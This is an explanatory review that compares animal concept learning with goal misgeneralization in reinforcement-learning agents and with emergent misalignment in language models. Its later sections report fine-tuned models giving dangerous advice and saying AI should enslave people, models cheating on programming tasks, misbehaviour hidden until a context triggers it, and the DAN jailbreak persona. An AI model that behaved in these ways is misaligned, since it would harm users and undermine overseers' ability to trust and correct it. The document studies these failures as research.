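In one early experiment, pigeons that had learned to match red and green then did fairly well with yellow and blue. Colombo and Scarf object that pigeons treat yellow as similar to red, and blue as similar to green. The birds may have been responding to the new colors as if they were the old ones.

*Macphail (1987) Revisited* considers a second experiment more convincing because the pigeons trained with shapes and then transferred to colors. Colombo and Scarf are still doubtful, since pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly even without earlier training. Accuracy on the first trials with the new colors would be better evidence than fast learning, because the birds would not yet have had a chance to learn them.

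Transfer can depend as much on the kind of new items as on the number of training items. Colombo and Scarf compare monkeys and pigeons that transferred readily when the new items were a color and a shape, but not when they were two shapes. This may be because two unfamiliar shapes are harder to tell apart, but the training items also differed between the two tests.

Other experiments used displays with many items. Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and colleagues trained pigeons with arrays of 16 icons that were either all identical or all different. The birds transferred well to arrays of new icons, but they may have been judging how varied each array looked. A standard measure of variety is entropy,

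H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the array taken up by icon i. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits and 16 different ones have 4 bits. An array with eight copies of one icon and eight others that are all different has 2.5 bits.

The pigeons' "different" responses fell off gradually as the experimenters replaced different icons with identical ones. Pigeons that understood "same" as people do might have kept answering "different" until every icon matched. When an array had only two icons, the birds performed at chance in one experiment and tended to answer "same" in another. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, closer to 0 than to 4, so a bird that judges variety would tend to call them "same".

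An array of 16 new icons has the same entropy (a measure of variety) as an array of 16 old ones, so the transfer test contains nothing new for a bird that sorts by variety. Wright and Katz therefore insisted on displays with just two pictures. Their pigeons also saw the first picture alone before the second appeared, which gave them a reason to treat the two as separate things.

### Does a larger set change the concept?

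Training with more pictures might make an animal switch from remembering pairs to comparing pictures, or it might just fill the gaps between remembered examples, as Wasserman suggested for picture categories.

The exemplar formula shows how an animal that only remembers pairs could appear to have learned a relation. Suppose the animal stores whole pairs, and the similarity between two pairs is the similarity of their upper pictures times the similarity of their lower ones. A new picture, x, has a similarity of 0.5 to one of the eight training pictures and 0.05 to each of the other seven. The pair (x, x) then has an average similarity of 0.033 to the "same" pairs and 0.008 to the "different" pairs. Since both kinds of trial were equally common, the formula gives a probability of about 0.80 that the animal will respond "same".

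This animal never compares the two pictures with each other, yet it usually gives the right answer for (x, x). If x has a similarity of only 0.05 to each of the eight pictures, the probability of a right answer drops to 0.50. A larger training set makes it more likely that a new picture resembles one in memory.

*Generalization hypothesis of abstract-concept learning* (2007) tested this account with data from rhesus monkeys, capuchins and pigeons. An animal that learns pairs one at a time should need more training with a larger set, because going from eight pictures to 16 raises the number of pairs from 64 to 256. But the animals took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures and needed fewer trials for each larger set. The study concluded that they were learning a rule, even under assumptions generous to the pair-by-pair account.

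The animals also did not do noticeably better with new pictures that people rated as similar to the training pictures. This is weaker evidence, because people's similarity judgments don't fully match those of pigeons, as the work with rock images showed. Zentall (2021), in *Sameness may be a natural concept that does not require learning*, is still concerned that when there are many training pictures, researchers cannot easily rule out some resemblance between the old pictures and the new ones.

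The Wright Lab proposes a third possibility: animals trained on a small same/different set do learn the relation, but apply it only to items within a restricted domain around the training items. A larger set would then widen the domain without changing the kind of concept. Psychologists had long assumed that an animal that fails with new items must have memorized the old ones. Wright did find memorized patterns in matching with the three-cartoon test, so animals may memorize in some tasks and learn a restricted relation in others.

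The drop in training time is good evidence that the animals did not memorize every pair in the large sets. It is weaker evidence of how broadly they can apply the concept, because the test pictures, though chosen to look unlike the training pictures, were still pictures in the same layout. The experiments do not show whether a pigeon would apply "same" to two sounds.

### From matching items to matching relations

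In a harder task, the animal must match one relation with another. If the sample is a pair of identical items, AA, the correct choice is another pair of identical items, BB, and not a mixed pair, CD. If the sample is a mixed pair, the correct choice is another mixed pair. No item in the correct pair appears in the sample, so matching individual items doesn't help.

Smirnova et al. (2015), in *Crows spontaneously exhibit analogical reasoning*, gave this task to two hooded crows. The birds had learned only to match identical items, by color, shape or number, and had transferred this to new items of the same kinds. They then matched relations without being trained to do so.

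The entropy objection applies here too. Two identical items have an entropy of 0 bits and two different ones have 1 bit, so a crow could match cards by whether their items are uniform. But the crows' training had not taught them to do this, so they must have extended matching to a property of the pair, whether or not one calls this analogy. With only two birds, the result doesn't show how common the ability is among crows.

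Ducklings need even less experience. Wright and Kelly describe a 2016 experiment in which Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik exposed newly hatched ducklings to a moving pair of objects for 25 minutes. Some ducklings saw an identical pair and others saw two different objects. After half an hour in the dark, the ducklings preferred to follow new pairs with the same relation as the pair they had seen. Wright and Kelly contrast this with the thousands of trials that animals need when they learn sameness through food rewards. They don't assume that a duckling could use the relation flexibly, and suggest testing imprinted ducks on the picture task as adults.

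*Learning same and different relations* (Gentner, 2021) is more skeptical, arguing from research on different species that many animals have a sense of similarity but few have abstract representations of "same" and "different". An animal could notice that two things look alike without having an idea of sameness that it can apply elsewhere. In this view, comparing examples helps people form such representations, and symbols for the relations help both people and chimpanzees. The crows are the hardest case for this account because they had no such symbols.

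### Shape matching by monkeys, children and adults

Relations also exist within a single shape. For example, two sides can be parallel, or two angles equal. An earlier study found that people, but not baboons, spot an odd shape more easily when it is regular, and some researchers concluded that only people encode such properties symbolically.

*Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys* (Li, Boni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matching-to-sample. Monkeys, preschool children and adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia, saw a shape and then chose which of two shapes matched it. The researchers estimated how strongly three measures of similarity influenced the choices. Two came from an early and a late layer of a neural network modeled on primate vision. The third was based on lists of discrete properties, such as right angles, parallel sides and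 symmetry.

| Group | Early visual layer | Late visual layer | Discrete properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | −0.15 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Preschoolers | −0.60 | 2.95 | 0.89 |
| Tsimane' adults | −1.56 | 3.77 | 0.51 |

A positive weight means the measure helps predict the group's choices. Discrete properties had about the same weight in monkeys as in adults, while the late visual layer had much more weight in people. When the researchers reanalyzed the earlier odd-one-out data, discrete properties had more weight in adults (1.06) than in preschoolers (0.65) or baboons (0.62). They concluded that monkeys and people differ in degree, not in kind.

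These weights show that the properties predict monkeys' choices, but monkeys could choose this way without representing "parallel" as a symbol. The researchers suggest that much of the apparently symbolic effect may come from recognizing shapes regardless of rotation. Unlike the picture experiments, this task measures which properties guide matching, not whether matching carries over to unfamiliar kinds of things.

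### Same and different in vision networks

Early image classifiers had trouble recognizing sameness. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained convolutional networks on simple puzzles with random shapes. The networks learned puzzles about the positions of shapes much more easily than puzzles about whether two shapes were the same. A network that received the two shapes separately had little difficulty judging sameness, which suggests that the hard part was picking out two things to compare. The 20 pecks may have helped pigeons pick out the things to compare.

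*Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* linked such failures to what psychologists call relational concepts, and argued that future systems would need some form of attention. By 2022, larger convolutional networks could learn the puzzles, but Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that the networks' accuracy fell substantially when the test images differed in visual style from the training images. Like pigeons trained with eight pictures, these networks had learned something that worked only for items similar to the ones they were trained on.

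Networks with broad earlier training did better. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues took networks already trained on large image collections and trained them further to judge sameness. Some transformers then judged sameness almost perfectly on kinds of images absent from this further training. Training on shapes without color or texture gave the best transfer, perhaps because it left the networks fewer easy features to rely on.

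### Reversed roles in small language models

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied how the variety of training data affects the way language models handle relations between words. They trained small models from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens, the units of text the models process. Each sequence gives one complete example of a rule and the start of a second example. In "cat sun cat, pen map", the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "pen". In "cat sun sun, pen map", it repeats the second, so the answer is "map".

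A model can find the rule by checking which earlier word the third one repeats. The researchers made a shortcut available by restricting the roles of some words. In the extreme version, half of the vocabulary appeared only in the first role ("cat" and "pen") during training, and the other half only in the second role ("sun" and "map"). A model can then find the rule from the third word alone. If that word is a first-role word, the answer is the fourth word. Otherwise, the answer is the fifth.

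The researchers then reversed the roles, which makes this a cue-conflict test. In "sun cat sun, map pen", the correct answer is "map". A model that uses the shortcut answers "pen" because the third word, "sun", had the second role before the reversal.

| Vocabulary | Roles in training | New sequences with trained roles | Reversed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | Unrestricted | Succeeds | Succeeds |
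| 100 tokens | Fully restricted | Succeeds | Fails |
| Much larger | Fully restricted | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The models failed when the vocabulary was small and each token had a fixed role. A small vocabulary alone was not enough to cause the failure. A larger vocabulary makes it harder to learn every token's role but no harder to check for a repeat.

A model could succeed with reversed roles without checking for repeats, by choosing whichever of the last two words belongs to the same half of the vocabulary as the third. This shortcut gives "map" in the example above, and it still gives the right answer every time the roles are reversed.

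Li and Webb also changed the models' internal activity directly. They first averaged a model's activity at the third word over many sequences that followed one rule, and did the same for the other rule. On a new sequence, they subtracted the first average and added the second. If the model represents the rule separately from the particular words, its answer should switch to the one the other rule requires. The flip rate is the share of sequences in which the answer switches this way.

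When models with unrestricted roles first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. Every model in this comparison had two million training sequences, so the difference came from the variety of tokens, not the amount of data. Variety in the rules also helped. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% after training on two rules and 95% after ten.

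The network's design mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% with a large vocabulary, though it took about twice as long as a transformer to learn the task. Attention may make such relations easier to learn, but it isn't necessary, at least when each item is a separate token.

As with the animals' set-size effect, models with equally good training scores had learned different things, and more varied items made learning the relation more likely. But the models' test reused trained tokens in new roles, so it resembles Wright's tests with untrained displays of trained cartoons more than a test with new pictures. A pigeon can see a new picture, but a language model has no useful representation of a token it has never seen.

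Longer training also affected the models and the animals differently. Models with 50 or 100 tokens developed high flip rates if training continued well after they had mastered the task. The pigeons that kept practicing with eight pictures never transferred, and the one monkey lost what transfer it had shown. Li and Webb trained each model on a single vocabulary from the start, so it is unclear whether starting with a small vocabulary would handicap a network later, as starting with a small set of pictures handicapped the pigeons.

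## Do learned goals generalize as learned categories do?

In simple simulated agents, learned goals largely generalize as learned categories do. Features that are easy to notice, or that an agent learned to value early, tend to determine what it pursues in new situations, much as they determine how a pigeon sorts new pictures. But goals can also fail in another way, because an agent may recognize what it was meant to pursue and still pursue something else.

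In a sorting experiment, the animal's choice is the only evidence of the category it has learned, so recognition and action are hard to tell apart. Researchers can separate them in a neural network by reading its internal activity. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Represented but Not Used* with three fairly small language models acting as agents. In one task, the model had to cross a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the squares next to it. They trained a probe, a simple linear model that estimated from the network's activity how good each move was. In 34% to 58% of situations, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it. In an online shopping task, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

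A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Luo and colleagues also changed the networks' activity directly. Pushing the activity in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the networks' choices. Pushing it the way it normally shifts when one action is better than another worked more reliably, and raised the largest network's average shopping reward from 0.36 to 0.45. The information could influence choices but often didn't. The same was true of what the waterbird networks had learned about birds.

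### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training adjusts its network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early case of goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

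This was a cue-conflict test, because "reach the coin" and "go to the end" had always required the same behavior during training. The agent's score alone could have hidden the failure. In a later study of *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

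Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall where levels ended, while its actor, the part that chooses actions, had learned to move right. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

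*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization by behavior. In the new situation, the system must still be capable of the intended task but behave in a way that fits some other goal. It does not have to represent that goal internally. One agent in the paper had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner competently and kept losing points, whereas an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

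In both cases, the reward correctly specified what the designers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such failures from goal misspecification, in which the reward or instruction itself poorly represents the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. But a few informative cases are not always enough. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, agents earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes, even after the monsters were gone. In training they had earned points for apples and never for shields, so they had the information to tell the two goals apart, but valuing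 shields too much had lost them very few points.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyze this mathematically. Suppose the best possible total reward in any level is 1, and the coin is out of place in one training level in 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training may never correct it. But its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, can be close to 1 in those levels. They therefore used a training method in which a second program keeps choosing levels with high regret. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization in any level the program can choose. Existing versions did better than standard training in simple grid worlds, but still failed sometimes.

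The method solves a problem that error-driven learning also causes in animals when errors are rare. But it works only if training includes the unusual levels and gives a correct reward in them.

### Yellow gems and red lines

A goal object can also have several features that always appear together. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

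The agent seemed to prefer color to shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific explanation. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. A digital image stores separate values for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red values, the green values or both. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training mazes.

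On a plain black background, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently. The pigeons trained on rings of colored circles also used different features from one another to reach the same accuracy. A developer who tests one trained agent may therefore learn little about the next one, even after repeating the training exactly.

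### One goal, then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. Their agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes toward an object with a particular color and shape. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, making 12 possible combinations.

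The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. In each test, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. Adding a new color, green, and two new shapes for the tests brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted every pair 100 times.

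Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects. An agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that scores 200 points more than another should be preferred 76% of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct.

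Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. The general preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw, so neither result is likely to hold for agents in general.

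Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

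This resembles blocking in animals. The agent already pursued red things, so it had little new to learn to reach the red cross. In some cases, its performance did not dip when the second stage began. An observer who watched only the second stage would have seen the agent reach red crosses competently, but could not have known that it favored red over the cross shape.

### A model with ten hidden values

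Brown and Young's explanation, which they call latent policy gradients, draws on the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, w. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features and S is a table that determines how quickly the model learns about each feature and how learning about one affects another. When the goal is the only object in the maze, the model pursues it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

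Training changes w in whatever direction increases p + τh(p). Here h(p) measures how uncertain the choice is, and τ is a constant that keeps the model from becoming completely certain. For a single goal, the slope of this expression is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

The first factor is zero when v reaches 1/τ, so 1/τ is the target for the features' total value, as λ is in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The factor p(1 − p) also slows learning when the choice is nearly certain.

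A simplified calculation shows how the model reproduces the agents' behavior. The fitted τ was 0.698, so the target is about 1.43. The fitted learning rates were about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. If every feature starts at zero and has no effect on the others, training on a red diamond divides 1.43 between red and diamond in the ratio 4.5 to 3.5. If the red cross comes next, red is already at 0.80, so red and cross share only the remaining 0.63.

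| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The diamond is absent from the second stage, so its value doesn't change. The cross ends with less than half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Reversing the order of the two stages reverses the agent's preference between crosses and diamonds.

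To test the full model, Brown and Young added 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model used the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. They measured its error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
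| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Without effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that only adds up feature values could have had an error below 0.125 on these agents, so the proposed model achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. It also predicted the results of two-stage training reasonably well without being fitted to any.

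The table only modestly supports the comparison with blocking, because a model that ignores training order did almost as well overall. Order mattered when two goals shared a feature, but this explained little of the total variation. The study also used a single network design and learning algorithm, at most two stages, and one random seed per agent. Averages over many agents partly compensate for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that any one agent's preferences could change with another seed. The model's additive values also cannot represent a goal such as "red crosses, but no other red things and no other crosses".

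### Does the action aim at its outcome?

An agent may go to red crosses because it expects a reward there, or because the sight of a red cross triggers the movement. Psychologists call the first goal-directed and the second habitual. Consistent preferences aren't enough to tell the two apart, since fixed reactions of different strengths would also produce them.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated goal-directed action from habit in 1981 using outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), the classic experiments instead paired the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. The rat is then allowed to press the lever again, but receives no food. According to *Predictive representations*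 (2024), a goal-directed rat should stop pressing because it no longer wants the food, while a habitual rat should continue because the pressing itself has not been devalued. Food is withheld during this test because a habitual rat that received the devalued food could learn from it to stop pressing.

In the simplest account, the goal-directed rat calculates the value of an action a from its possible outcomes o:

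value(a) = Σ P(o | a) V(o).

The habitual rat uses a single stored number, Q(a), built up from past rewards. Suppose pressing always brings a pellet worth 1. Both methods then give pressing a value of 1, and the two rats press equally often. When the pellet's value falls to 0, the other rat's value for pressing falls to 0 immediately, while Q(a) stays at 1 until the habitual rat presses and gets nothing worthwhile.

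Rats can change from one kind of control to the other. After extensive training, they often keep pressing for food they no longer want, unless the experimenter has disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits. So more practice at the same task can change what an action depends on without visibly changing the action. Habits are harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes five failed attempts by Sanne de Wit and colleagues to create them through long training.

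Passing the test does not prove that an animal plans. It could store how often each action eventually leads to each outcome, and combine these frequencies with the outcomes' current values. *Predictive representations* points out that an animal that learns this way would also stop pressing for devalued food. To detect such learning, an experimenter can change which outcome a later step leads to, without changing the outcomes' values, so that the stored frequencies are out of date.

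Some tests on AI agents come close to outcome devaluation. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which the choices of GPT-3, an early language model, suggested it was using knowledge of which actions led to which outcomes. The agent that followed a misleading partner faced a test that was harder in one respect, because it could observe the points it was losing and still didn't change course. Langosco and colleagues proposed a measure of whether a path looks more like an agent pursuing a goal or following a fixed program. In a small grid world, the measure gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 7% to a path that got stuck. But a well-practiced habit can also produce an efficient path.

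A full devaluation test is impossible for many game-playing agents. The CoinRun agent's weights no longer change after training, for example, and none of its inputs indicate what a coin is worth. A language model agent, however, can read that the outcome has become worthless. Schulz and Scheuber propose a test in which one copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues the outcome and tests both copies without feedback. They would also ask each copy which action earns which outcome, and switch off the internal pathway from cue to response, if they can find one. They consider this last step, which resembles disrupting the striatum in rats, the most informative because many different mechanisms can solve such a simple task.

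### When a change spreads to the whole set

A learner's goal may cover a whole category, or it may be a collection of separate responses that happen to agree. An experimenter can test this by changing the outcome for some members of the category and seeing whether the learner's responses to the other members also change.

In 1988, William Vaughan divided photographs of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 40, and pigeons earned grain for pecking at one set but not the other. Once they had learned this, he repeatedly reversed which set was rewarded. Eventually, the birds needed to see only a few slides after a reversal before they switched their responses to the rest. The slides in a set had nothing in common except their history of reward, so the pigeons had come to treat each set as a unit. Psychologists call this functional equivalence, and it corresponds to the fourth of Herrnstein's five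 levels.

Soto and Wasserman report that pigeons can also form such units of equivalent items when the items share a particular reward or are associated with the same other stimulus. They describe neurons in a region of the pigeon forebrain that respond similarly to pictures that look different but call for the same response. An additive model like Brown and Young's has no such units. If red crosses became worthless, the change would reach other objects only through the features that the model treats as related.

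Vaughan tested the birds on slides they already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how a pigeon would assign a new tree to one of the sets. But it suggests that a trainer could use a few examples to correct a learner's behavior toward a whole category, if the learner had grouped the cases as the trainer does. If the learner had grouped them differently, the same examples could change behavior that the trainer didn't mean to change.

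### What did the insecure code teach?

Jan Betley and colleagues found something like this in language models in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then misbehaved even in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving dangerous advice and saying that AI should enslave people. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

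The examples fit several concepts, including "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", so the model faced the same ambiguity as the learner with the flamingo and the tuna. Betley and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misbehavior almost disappeared. What the model learned from the code therefore depended on whether writing it went against the user's interests.

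Researchers have proposed several reasons why models learn the broader concept. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a character the model already learned from its training text. Schulz and Scheuber describe a reasoning model that, after being rewarded for giving incorrect advice, more often named characters such as DAN in its written reasoning. DAN is a persona that people invented to get models to drop their safety rules. In 2025 OpenAI researchers also found an internal feature linked to morally questionable characters, and they could increase or reduce the misbehavior by strengthening or weakening that feature.

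Another explanation is that the broader concept is easier to learn. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and could limit the damage to medicine only by penalizing changes in the models' answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models learned to misbehave generally, which fitted the examples well with a smaller change to the weights than misbehaving only in medicine. If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment resembles reliance on texture and other shortcuts in that the model learns the easier concept, although here that concept is more general than the intended one.

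The two explanations are compatible, since a character the model already represents may need only a small change to become dominant. Unlike Vaughan's pigeons, which built up their sets through repeated reversals, the language model probably had its category before fine-tuning began, and a few thousand examples were enough to select it.

If training examples suggest the wrong concept, trainers can try to suggest another one. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other misbehavior. However, good results on ordinary test questions may not mean that such a remedy has worked. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that common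 remedies can hide the misbehavior, which then appears only when something in the context triggers it.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest a further control, which they call a told copy: the original model with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt and its weights unchanged. If the told copy misbehaves in the same way as the fine-tuned model, reading the examples is enough to produce the effect. If it doesn't, and it can use such material in other tasks, fine-tuning added something. The result would help show whether fine-tuning teaches a new concept or brings out one that a prompt could also bring out. None of the 43 studies they reviewed had run this control.

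### Could a reflective agent correct its own goal?

A capable AI system might notice that its training left its goal ambiguous, work out what its developers probably meant, and change its behavior. Pigeons can't reason about an experimenter's intentions in this way. If capable AI systems do, the animal experiments and the early game-playing agents would be poor evidence of how those systems' goals generalize.

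Some evidence suggests that agents can partly generalize learned goals. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning, without any reward information, in test levels where the coin was no longer at the end. It went back for the coin where a standard agent stayed stuck. Its designers had built it to extend concepts to new situations, which suggests that a system can handle an ambiguity if its developers prepare it for one.

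But noticing the ambiguity does not resolve it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and both strategies are perfect in training. A system that learned the second could reflect for a long time without finding an error, because it would have made none by its own standard.

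A system may also understand the intended goal and still not pursue it. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of learners will arrive at the same concepts, so a capable system may well learn the concept its developers had in mind. An agent could know that its developers wanted it to get the coin and still aim for the end of the level. Luo and colleagues' models often failed to use information they had about better actions, but these were small models that wandered in circles, so they are weak evidence about how a much more capable model would behave.

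Correction can also come too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent that never stopped learning earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward, so nothing in its experience favored chopping sustainably over chopping as fast as possible. Once skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

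The objection is strongest for a system whose goal is to do what its developers intend, because such a system has a reason to treat its understanding as open to correction and to ask when in doubt. But it has to learn when to ask, and what it learns can generalize wrongly too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, in which the computer asked the user for each value before answering. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model output the question "What's 6?" It handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, so a test with only those problems would not have revealed the mistake.

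## Why should results from animals hold for AI?

There are two main reasons to expect some results from animals to hold for AI. Animals and networks may form the same concepts because they learn about the same world, and they may make the same mistakes because both learn from error. The second reason is more useful for predicting which feature will control a choice. The main objections are that animals differ from AI systems in their senses, past and lack of language, and that the experiments are small and hard to compare fairly.

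### Does the same world produce the same concepts?

John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives a very general argument that it does. An abstraction is a short summary of a system that keeps whatever matters for predicting things far away from it. In a sealed box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble all information about where each molecule was, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. Those three numbers are then all that anyone can usefully know about the gas. The hypothesis combines three claims:

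1. Most physical systems have such short summaries.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought, such as "tree".
3. Many kinds of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth intends the third claim to cover animals as well as machines. It predicts that a pigeon and a network that both have to deal with trees will sort new trees much as people do. Herrnstein's pigeons did so. The macaques' failure with culturally defined categories doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a monkey has no use for such categories. But since the hypothesis fits both results, each supports it only weakly.

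People care about trees and other people, not arrangements of molecules, so an AI system with the same concepts as people could represent what they care about. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a review of the evidence, reports that Wentworth put the chance of this at about 70% for a broad class of systems trained to predict. Even if such a representation exists, he gave only a 10–20% chance that a second system, given access to it and trained on human judgments, would end up aligned. One reason is that "what people say about their values" is probably also an easy concept to learn, and it fits human feedback better than the values themselves do.

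In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one reader argued that "tree" depends mostly on trees, whereas "justice" also depends on people's evolved social instincts, which another learner would not share. Wentworth replied that a mind's needs affect which concepts it uses, but that the available concepts are distinct. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but any two people who have one will mean the same thing by it. A system's senses also affect which concepts it has. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white camera, and notes that the second could well lack the concept "blue".

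Even if the hypothesis is true, it only predicts which concepts a learner will have, not which one it will use to make a choice. A learner could have both "bird" and "flying animal" as concepts and still wrongly use "flying animal" to decide whether a penguin is a bird.

### What do large networks have in common?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and train on more varied tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

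To compare two networks, the researchers found each item's nearest neighbors in both and calculated the share that matched. If three of an item's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better were also more like vision networks, although the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

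*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains have converged on the same model of the world, larger and more general networks should also match brains better. The evidence from macaques is mixed, since the most accurate vision networks predict the activity of macaque neurons less well than some earlier networks.

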